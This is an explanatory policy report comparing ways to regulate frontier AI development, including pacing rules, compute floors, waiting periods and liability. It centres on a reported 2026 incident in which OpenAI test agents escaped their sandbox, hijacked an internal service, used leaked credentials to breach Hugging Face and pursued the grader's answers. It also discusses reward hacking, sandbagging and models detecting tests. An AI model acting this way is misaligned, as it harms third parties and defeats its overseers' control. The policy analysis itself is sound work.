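# Regulating how frontier AI is developed: liability, pre-approval, standards, audits and safety plans compared with limits on speed

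## What a rule on AI development could act on

Frontier AI regulation covers what governments require of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. During 2026 the heads of several of these companies called for slower progress, and much of the argument since then has been about what the law should regulate. One camp wants pacing, which means deliberately delaying when anyone develops AI above a given capability. Another prefers process rules, which govern how a developer works but not how fast. They cover the precautions it takes, the tests it runs, whose permission it needs and who monitors it. Liability, which is older than either approach and needs no new agency, makes developers pay for the harm they cause.

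Choosing among these options requires some knowledge of how a company makes a model, because a lot can go wrong before any customer uses it.

### From pretraining to release

A frontier model starts with pretraining. Over weeks or months, thousands of chips adjust a huge set of numbers, called weights, until the model can predict the next fragment of text across a large collection of writing and code. The model then holds a great deal of knowledge but has not yet acted on anything. The hazards at this stage are mostly indirect. Someone may steal the weights, or the model may have abilities that the developer has not yet measured.

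In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or filling in a spreadsheet, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens behavior that scores well. The model has to run code, open files and sometimes browse the web, and a model working this way is called an agent. Developers confine agents to sandboxes, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud, some with internet access and some without. This is the first stage at which a model can do damage by its own actions. Bad habits also form here, because an agent that cheats its way to the right answer earns the same reward as one that did the work, and training then makes cheating more likely. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

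Capability tests measure what a model can do, so that the developer knows which safeguards to build. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July incident, the company tests the upper limit of a model's hacking ability without the filters that would normally block high-risk cyber activity. This is a sensible way to measure that ability, but it means that safety during the test depends heavily on the sandbox.

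The company then uses the model internally. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, observe that AI companies appear to use their best models in-house for weeks to months before releasing them to the public. Much of this use is for writing code and running experiments for the next model, work that becomes recursive self-improvement as humans do less of it. Fist and Khan worry that a model with harmful tendencies could take charge of developing its successor, and that the gap between what a company has and what everyone else has could widen. They concede that these risks are hard to evaluate with the existing evidence.

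Release is the last stage, and in some ways the best protected. The public version of a model comes with standing instructions, filters and automated reviewers that research versions often lack. But a law that applies only from release onward doesn't cover models that are never released, including the one behind the incident that started the 2026 debate.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

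In May and June 2026 OpenAI trained several research models for internal use, including one trained to be highly persistent and to work well with other agents. In early July it tested this model and its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software and bring back a string of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI later identified 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had ever answered correctly. Some of these were impossible. Agents stuck on those 198 tasks caused most of the events that followed.

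OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but they shared access to an internal service that supplied software packages. They turned it into a message board and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. They then used login credentials that other people had left exposed online to get into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they looked for information about how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the correct flags, but they carried on because they wrongly expected OpenAI's grader to check how they had got the flags.

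The best source on the scale of the incident is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produced with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the message board without permission, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. The law firm Holland & Knight instead writes that about 1,200 agents escaped their sandbox. Greenblatt (2026), a summary by the Redwood researcher under the same title, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for around 5% of the activity. These are rounded figures from a short inquiry in which three people spent six days at OpenAI, studied mainly July 7 to 13, and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

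The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine, took production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account at a second, unnamed company and broke into an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents could also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), the legal scholar Keith Porcaro, writing while details were still emerging, judged the known loss of data fairly benign because it consisted of answers to a test. He was more concerned with who should pay when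 the next target is more sensitive.

For anyone designing a rule, the sequence of discovery may matter more than the damage:

- In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules.
- On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing much the same. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it.
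- On July 4 the agents' activity knocked the package service offline. OpenAI found that they had gained administrator control, repaired the service, and resumed its cyber tests on July 7.
- From July 11 to 13 the agents compromised Hugging Face, which disclosed an intrusion on July 16 without knowing the source.
- On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
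- On July 19 an alert about OpenAI's internal systems prompted the investigation that, a day later, tied its agents to the breach. The company went public on July 21.

OpenAI thus had several warnings, and the agents' continued intrusion into its own network finally exposed its role. The company has since argued that safeguards it already used elsewhere would have helped a great deal. It was not running its monitors, which read the reasoning that models write out as they work, on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In a later trial, giving the model the instructions and software setup of the public ChatGPT cut its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both findings are plausible, but they are OpenAI's own and made with hindsight, and the METR inquiry did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

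Afterwards OpenAI locked away the research model's weights, halted all work with it, and paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. The pause lasted a little over two weeks for the most capable of those, GPT-6 Astra, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. The largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory for its stronger models whenever they train or take tests with tools, and told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

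### Sorting the instruments

Possible rules on AI development differ in whether they act before or after harm, and in whether they target speed (dates, computing power, capability) or conduct (precautions, permission, oversight).

| Instrument | When it acts | Target | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Before harm | Speed | The law caps the computing power that goes into AI research, imposes waiting periods, or holds back models above a set capability. |
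| Approval regulation | Before harm | Conduct | A developer must run required tests and obtain a regulator's permission before it goes on. |
| Standards | Before harm | Conduct | An expert body, public or private, writes down the precautions that developers should take, and may offer some legal protection in return. |
| Safety plan | Before harm | Conduct | The developer states which risks it will test for, what limits it sets and what it will do on reaching them, and the law holds it to that. |
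| Audits and embedded evaluators | Before harm | Conduct | Outsiders, some with continuing access much like an employee's, check whether the developer does what it claims. |
| Negligence | After harm | Conduct | The developer pays for harm that it caused by failing to take reasonable care. |
| Strict liability | After harm | Conduct, by way of its cost | The developer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. |

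A limit on speed is harder to specify. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing by its result, the time at which AI above a specified capability appears within a jurisdiction. Many different legal measures could fit that definition, and they differ a good deal in how much delay they cause. Nothing in the table limits speed after harm has occurred, but OpenAI did so voluntarily when it paused training, and a legislature could make such a pause compulsory.

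The line between acting before something goes wrong and acting afterward is also blurry. Liability affects what a developer does in advance if the developer expects to be sued, and an audit often finds things that have already gone wrong. A rule can also fit more than one row. An approval rule slows development whenever the tests take time, and some proposals deliberately combine limits on speed with rules on conduct by letting a company advance only as fast as its safety work does.

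The stage of development at which a rule starts to apply matters as much as its place in the table. A duty to test models before sale would not have covered OpenAI's research model, but a duty to monitor every agent in training would have applied to it from May, as would a cap on the computing power used for the training run.

### From the employees' letter to Amodei's five principles

In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. Neither Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, nor Sam Altman of OpenAI signed it.

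On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An archived count lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Fist and Khan later put the number above 1,300. *Pacing the Frontier* argues that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that no company or country can easily slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, the statement asks for the ability to slow down but does not call for a slowdown. The signatories still disagreed among themselves. One Google employee warned that deliberate pacing could do more harm than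 good, but signed because a planned approach would still be better than a panicked one.

Amodei (2026) went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing the growth of capabilities because AI is playing an increasing part in building its own successors and because of the July incident. He granted that the incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no better might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that developers in democratic countries then agree, with government help, on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek an understanding with China and other authoritarian states.

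Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the essay, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Governments were much less supportive. President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI, as quoted by the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that the race was dangerous but asked why the industry should police itself, and noted that the man proposing the terms ran the company in the lead. That same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal rules exist.

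The second essay appeared on November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, but outlined legislation built on five principles. They are, with details from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and from Common Dreams:

1. Risk assessments: a developer assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or deploying one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
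2. Testing and auditing: government agencies or licensed third parties test frontier models, and the government can block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier developer gives outside assessors roughly the access that an employee has.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement: a developer waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
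5. Pacing the frontier: models that reach certain levels of capability may not go into training or deployment without matching improvements in safety and security.

The outline draws on most of the table above. Its first three items are process rules, the fourth limits speed directly, and the fifth makes speed depend on conduct. Amodei also wants existing negligence law to stay in force, so that complying with the new rules would not shield a company from lawsuits. The blogger thezvi quotes this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees with it.

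Alongside the essay, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei argued that six weeks is substantial in a field where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Casar answered that the country needs a ban, not a blog post. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supported the first three principles but wanted AI research paused as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, liked much of the essay but doubted the company, noting that the one federal bill Anthropic had lobbied for contained none of these measures. Bullock suggested drafting the bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

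## Limiting the speed of progress

Supporters of pacing point out that safety work takes calendar time. Researchers have to watch how a new model behaves, work out why it goes wrong, try a remedy, and check that the remedy hasn't just taught the model to hide the problem. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models then gave researchers little to study, since they couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Current models can do both. Amodei expects that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent the time on alignment (getting models to behave as intended).

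AI-assisted research is leaving less time for safety work and legislation. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were gaining capability about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that help from AI probably explained most of the difference. The estimate is rough, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. At double the pace, models gain as much capability during a year-long safety project as they used to gain in two years. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, notes that legislating becomes difficult once passing a bill takes longer than a generation of models lasts. He thinks even AI enthusiasts have a reason to support pacing, because runaway progress at the frontier would be the most likely cause of a drastic government crackdown.

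Pacing also appeals to people who worry about enforcement. An inspector can count the hours that chips spend on a task or look up the date a model finished training, but deciding whether a model is safe takes judgment. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover expects auditors to approve dangerous models anyway because so much money is at stake. Lifland and colleagues add that a limit on computing power applies equally to every frontier company, so a government would struggle to use it against a company it disliked. A company could still bribe officials to ignore a breach, but a breach of a numerical limit is easier to prove than a biased judgment.

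However, these quantities are only loosely related to danger. Lifland and colleagues accept this, and would prefer to cap each company's assessed risk if assessors became good enough. Fist and Khan warn in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that slowing down could also delay new cures and other large benefits. So they would have the government build the tools for pacing now, but use them only if automated AI research turns out to be as risky as its developers fear.

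### A pause, compute floors and a nine-month lag

The most detailed designs come from Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who developed them in about a week in August 2026 and called them tentative. They propose that the US government start with the simplest measure and move on to better but more difficult ones.

The simplest limit is a temporary pause. The government could order each frontier developer to use its compute (computing power) only for answering outside customers' requests with finished models (inference), and to leave any surplus chips idle. The company would then have no legal way to train a better model, even for its own use. Customers would notice little at first, because they could go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini exactly as they do today, as Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. Lifland and colleagues think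 the government could impose a pause with almost no preparation, but they regard it as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

One way to limit the speed of progress is to set compute floors. Each developer would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, which leaves no more than 5% for making models more capable. The customer floor lets companies keep earning money while they do less research. Outside auditors with access much like an employee's would check that the customers are real and that the company isn't training on what those customers produce.

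Requiring companies to publish everything in the safety share makes it less important for a regulator to separate safety research from capability research. Most research improves both, and the regulator would know much less about it than the company does. A company that used the safety share to make its models more capable would pay the full cost and give the results to its competitors.

However, publication may discourage researchers from testing their ideas on the company's best models and production code, for fear of leaking them, and safety work on outdated systems is less useful. Lifland and colleagues would therefore allow some exceptions, such as for code that reveals how a model is built, and let auditors decide whether to grant more. They would start with a floor of 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it to improve capabilities, and raise it toward 25%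 once the arrangement was producing real safety results.

Their alternative to the floors is a nine-month lag between when a model finishes training and when it can carry out or assist with AI research. In early December 2026, a company's researchers could use only models that finished training by early March. The company could still sell its newer models, so the public would get each model before the company could use it to build the next one. At present, companies usually use a model for this before releasing it. The lag would also delay when a model becomes capable enough to sabotage AI research or to shape its successor to share its goals.

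A lag slows research considerably when AI is improving quickly, because a nine-month-old model is then far behind a new one. When progress is slow, the old model is almost as good and the lag has little effect. Lifland and colleagues see this as a political advantage, since people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect little effect and so have less reason to oppose the rule.

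They are less certain about when to start. They all favor strict pacing from roughly the point when companies would rather dismiss every human software engineer than give up AI. Their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether strict pacing would already be worthwhile today. They all support moderate trials now so that governments and companies can practice.

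### What the floors would do to 100 units of compute

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for capability research. The 60 is an assumption, close to the 64% in a sample disclosure that *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) includes to illustrate a later version of the proposal.

| Use of compute | Before | Under the floors |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 60 | 5 |
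| Outside customers, safety research and everything else | 40 | 95 (70 for customers, 25 for published safety research) |
| Capability research including spillover | 60 | 10 |

The last row is there because some safety research also makes models more capable. Lifland and colleagues treat this spillover as equal to another 5 units of capability research. The company's effective research compute thus falls from 60 units to 10, a sixfold cut. (The 60 units could have some spillover too, which the example ignores.)

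ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before, so a sixfold cut in effective compute doesn't make progress six times slower. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each step takes three times as much compute and that the company's total compute also triples every year. Without the floors, the company climbs one step a year. With them, its effective compute drops from 60 units to 10, then grows to 30 after one year and 90 after two, passing the original 60 after about 20 months. From then on, the company climbs a step a year again, about 20 months behind where it would have been.

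This example leaves out a lot. Progress wouldn't stop completely for 20 months, since small experiments still teach researchers something, but weaker models are less help with research, which would lengthen the delay. The example also depends on the company's total compute continuing to grow, so that 5% of it grows too. A fixed cap would be much tighter after a few years. Westover suggests one that would limit spending on compute for AI research to 10% of a company's total compute spending at the end of 2026.

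Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean the period when AI research run by AI speeds itself up. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put something more durable in place.

It also matters when the extra time comes. According to Lifland and colleagues, a constant percentage gains most of its time while models are still relatively weak, although time would be most valuable later, when models are more dangerous and more useful for safety research. The nine-month lag does better because it allows faster progress than the floors at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones.

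### Amodei's waiting period and Anthropic's own delay

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is a lag of the same kind, but much shorter. In the passage that Lifland quotes, it covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Companies have for years used AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. Amodei wants to draw a line somewhere between that and a model building its successor with no human involved, which he thinks may soon be possible and believes no company should attempt. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, safety work would be exempt, and Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute.

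Anthropic is trying a shorter version, in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei said the company may lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Critics responded harshly. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made the optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude would separate the takeoff of self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days.

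The six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run is a different kind of measure because it happens once and delays only one part of the work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research has continued. The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate the effects of the delay and both waiting periods. The table gives the median results, with Larsen and Dean's estimate for comparison.

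| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 15% cap on compute for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days for every improved model, from January 2027 | About 2 months to fully automated AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to the automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 14 days for every new model, throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
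| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

These figures all come from one group, which favors a much stronger slowdown, and the medians come from wide distributions. Lifland also thinks the last one is slightly too low. The ranking still makes sense, because a waiting period applies again to every new model, so its effects can add up, while delaying a single training run lets researchers keep improving existing models. Amodei is right that six weeks is a long time in a close commercial race, but a delay of that length does very little to postpone dangerous AI.

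The delay also had purposes other than postponement, which the estimate doesn't measure. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow, and began requiring tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei said the delay also helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The six weeks were useful if they made the January model better protected and better behaved, even if the model arrives only slightly later.

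It is harder to say how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that no outsider saw the original November date, and that in October Anthropic's prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. The company also released two new models on November 9, ten days before its stock market debut. Anthropic has since held back the general release of newer models, and *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that the company probably did move the training run, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But nobody outside Anthropic can check the dates, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to start training.

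### Loopholes

Leicht observes that limits on research inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but thinks they look fairly easy to game. Lifland and colleagues discuss several ways to game them, and their answers to these vary in quality.

A company that expects a pause could stockpile training data and use it when training resumes. It could also get data from its customers, for example by paying an outside firm to run its models on practice tasks and send back the graded results. Lifland and colleagues would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on anything their customers produce. If auditors can enforce the ban, it would stop companies from getting data through customers, but it wouldn't affect data gathered beforehand. Their only answer to stockpiling is that the company couldn't train on the stockpile during the pause. That is good enough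 for a stopgap of a few months, but in a longer pause, unused resources would pile up. Lifland and colleagues themselves worry that the spare compute left over when an international agreement collapsed could set off a very fast takeoff.

Limits on compute also wouldn't stop engineers from making models more efficient to run. During a full pause, the savings could only go to customers. Under the floors, they would also let a company do more with its remaining 5%. Lifland and colleagues propose that the government measure how capable frontier models are, including unreleased ones, and raise the floors if progress is too fast. They suggest using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score.

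Companies would then have a reason to keep their scores down. A developer might train a model to do badly on tests of AI research, which is called sandbagging. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on such tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of sandbagging. They also propose keeping some tests private.

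That may work against a cheating company, but the measurements themselves are unreliable. Rodriguez reports that in safety tests OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, so a model might distort its results without its developer's help. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all.

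Even if Lambert is right, the basic floors and the nine-month lag would still work, because they depend on chip-hours and dates. Amodei's waiting period is more vulnerable because it applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities. Someone has to decide what counts as significant, and a developer could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. The estimates for the 60-to-90-day wait assume that it covers every step, an assumption Lifland calls generous.

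The exemption for safety research is another weakness of the waiting period. Under the floors, a company has to publish the work it counts as safety research. Anthropic's 14-day trial has no such requirement, and Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself what counts as safety work rather than capability work. For the nine-month lag, Lifland and colleagues would ideally exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. They also mention the option of allowing AI-assisted safety research only within the published share.

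All of these rules also depend on knowing what a company's chips are doing. A firm could keep to a lag on the computers auditors can see and break it on the others. For this reason, Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to start by publishing audited accounts of their compute. Each company would log its workloads, including who ran them, on which chips and for how many hours. In the full version of the compute reallocation proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that basic logging wouldn't stop a company determined to cheat, but argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that is a share of all compute, it is more than the 5% that the August floors leave for capability research. A cap of 15% would leave more room for error.

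### The case for a ban

Sanders and Casar consider even well-designed pacing too weak. Their bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would permanently ban what Casar describes as AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The bill would also pause advanced AI development, outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Reason reports in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026).

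The argument for a ban is that a waiting period or a compute floor only delays a more powerful model that companies will eventually build. If nobody could control that model, the delay would help only if people used it to find a way to control the model or to agree never to build it. Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also rejects a halt because it would sacrifice great benefits and might let authoritarian states build more powerful AI first.

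The AI Futures Project is closer to Sanders and Casar than its careful percentages suggest. Westover would use a domestic slowdown to seek an international ban that would last until there is a science of building powerful AI safely. The main difference is that this ban has a condition for ending, while the bill's prohibition on superintelligence is meant to be permanent.

A ban wouldn't avoid the measurement problem either. Someone would have to decide which models are superintelligent or show the precursor traits, and Reason's article contends that the bill would cover AI that already exists. The bill is also unlikely to become law soon. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate. But President Trump opposes any binding regulation of AI, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290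 House members.

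## Making developers pay for harm

Pacing rules and bans require officials to decide in advance how much AI progress is too much. Liability law leaves that decision to the developer, which has to pay if its work harms someone. Supporters consider this an advantage because developers know far more about their own models than officials do.

Suppose an experiment is worth $10 million to an AI company but has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $20 million, so a company that has to pay for the damage would lose $10 million on average by going ahead. It should cancel the experiment or make it safer. One of its engineers may know of a safety measure that a regulator might never have heard of, such as a $1 million change to the sandbox that cuts the chance of damage to 0.1%. With that change, the expected damage falls to $2 million and the experiment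 is worth running.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil makes this argument for frontier AI in general. Weil also expects liability to start to slow development only when it should, as the risks of a new model approach its benefits. As long as the benefits clearly exceed the risks, a developer can cover the expected harm and continue at about the same pace.

Mathias Biilmann (2026), in *Natural pacing through human accountability*, reaches a similar conclusion from running the software company Netlify. Biilmann argues that a business can't survive if it keeps causing accidents, so holding companies accountable will create a "natural pacing" without any rules about what research they may do. Biilmann cites the robotaxi company Waymo, which expanded only as fast as it could operate safely, and its competitor Cruise, which collapsed after launching driverless rides too early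 and having a car involved in an accident with a pedestrian. But Cruise is an awkward example, because California's motor vehicle department had a large part in stopping the company by suspending its permits after that accident.

People who favor liability disagree about whether existing law is strong enough. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, would rely on existing law. After Amodei's first essay, he told AI companies to stop pretending they need "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. Biilmann doesn't ask for a new legal standard either. The New York Times editorial board, in a piece that DT Next reprinted, wants victims to start suing now, because judges can fit old rules to AI only by deciding real cases. The board also thinks states could hold AI companies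 to a stricter standard. It calls liability an incomplete answer and wants a federal commission to license new models, but doesn't expect one soon. Weil and Porcaro want the stricter standard, under which a developer pays for harm however careful it was.

### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

Most American liability for accidents is based on negligence. The victim has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a foreseeable injury. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that AI developers already owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone their work foreseeably puts at risk, including people who have no contract with them. Courts decide what care was reasonable by considering precedent, expert opinion and industry practice. A company that broke a safety law or skipped a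 precaution that its competitors take will usually have trouble defending itself.

However, courts apply this test narrowly. Weil compares it to a car accident case, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large vehicle. In an AI case, a court would probably ask whether the company ran the usual tests, not whether it should have trained the model at all.

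This weakens the argument that liability makes developers weigh every experiment. Under negligence law, the company in the example above could take the usual precautions, run the $10 million experiment, and owe nothing if it went wrong, even though the expected damage was twice what the experiment was worth. Existing law gives developers a good reason to keep up with accepted practice but much less reason to do better, and accepted practice in AI safety may not be good enough.

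Product liability applies to companies that sell defective products. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mix of strict and negligence-like rules that varies by state. Courts have rarely had to decide whether software is a product, and have mostly said it isn't unless it comes inside a physical one. If they decide that AI models are products, the doctrine will matter most for models in public use. The Times board mentions two lawsuits of this general kind. In one, the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the suspect plan the attack. In the other, a mother accused the company Character.AI of encouraging her 14-year-old son to kill himself.

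Strict liability requires a company to pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. A tiger's owner would have to pay for harm the tiger did even if its cage had an excellent lock. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, says that someone who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked is responsible for what the tiger does. Nelson's example is a case of negligence, because the owner failed to lock the cage.

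Courts decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by considering how large its risks are, how far reasonable care can reduce them, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Only a few companies train frontier models, and the risks may be unusually large, so van der Merwe and colleagues think the doctrine could conceivably apply. But courts rarely add to the activities they treat as abnormally dangerous, and they usually don't apply strict liability to a dangerous object after its maker has sold it. Legislatures can act faster. The Times board cites the law professor Bryan Choi, who notes that lawmakers imposed strict liability on early aviation.

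### Who could sue over the July incident

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim against OpenAI, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on July 31 that the company would not take legal action for the time being (The Straits Times, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*). He instead asked OpenAI to publish the complete record of what its agents did and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense work (Jacobs, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). The other companies the agents broke into could also sue if they can show a loss.

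A negligence claim could make a strong case that OpenAI didn't take enough care. OpenAI turned off its hacking filters, didn't run its monitors on the tests, and resumed testing three days after it found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The company would also struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an escape, because its own staff had seen an agent reach the internet in late May. Two years earlier, Van der Merwe and colleagues had described a similar hypothetical case, in which a company tests a model's abilities by having it write a computer worm that escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. They thought the developer would plausibly be liable. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the news agency AFP that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent, but that later defendants won't be able to.

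The claim is weakest on damage. The general duty of care protects people and their property, but the duties that cover other losses are more limited. OpenAI's agents mostly copied credentials, code and test answers. Hugging Face would have to persuade a court that negligence law covers the cost of investigating and cleaning up after an intrusion, and that cost might be too small to justify a lawsuit.

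Product liability fits poorly because OpenAI had not sold the research model behind most of the activity, and the harm came from an in-house test. Strict liability fits better in that respect, since the dangerous thing never left its owner's possession. Porcaro calls the incident a perfect example of an ultrahazardous (or abnormally dangerous) activity. Under strict liability, a jury wouldn't have to study the latest research to decide what reasonable care means. Porcaro would also let a victim recover the full amount from either the company that hosts a model or the one that uses it.

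Porcaro admits that courts have traditionally reserved this doctrine for activities that risk physical injury or property damage. Another obstacle may be OpenAI's finding that ChatGPT's public setup made the model far less likely to attack infrastructure. If ordinary precautions remove most of the danger, running the test without them is closer to careless driving than to blasting. That would weaken a strict liability claim but help a victim prove negligence.

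A victim would have a much easier case if a human employee had done the same thing. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* explains, citing Weil, that an employer is automatically liable for what its staff do on the job. The law doesn't yet treat an AI agent as an employee in this sense.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself in a civil case by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Les Leopold, writing in Common Dreams, notes that the company can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else shares the blame.

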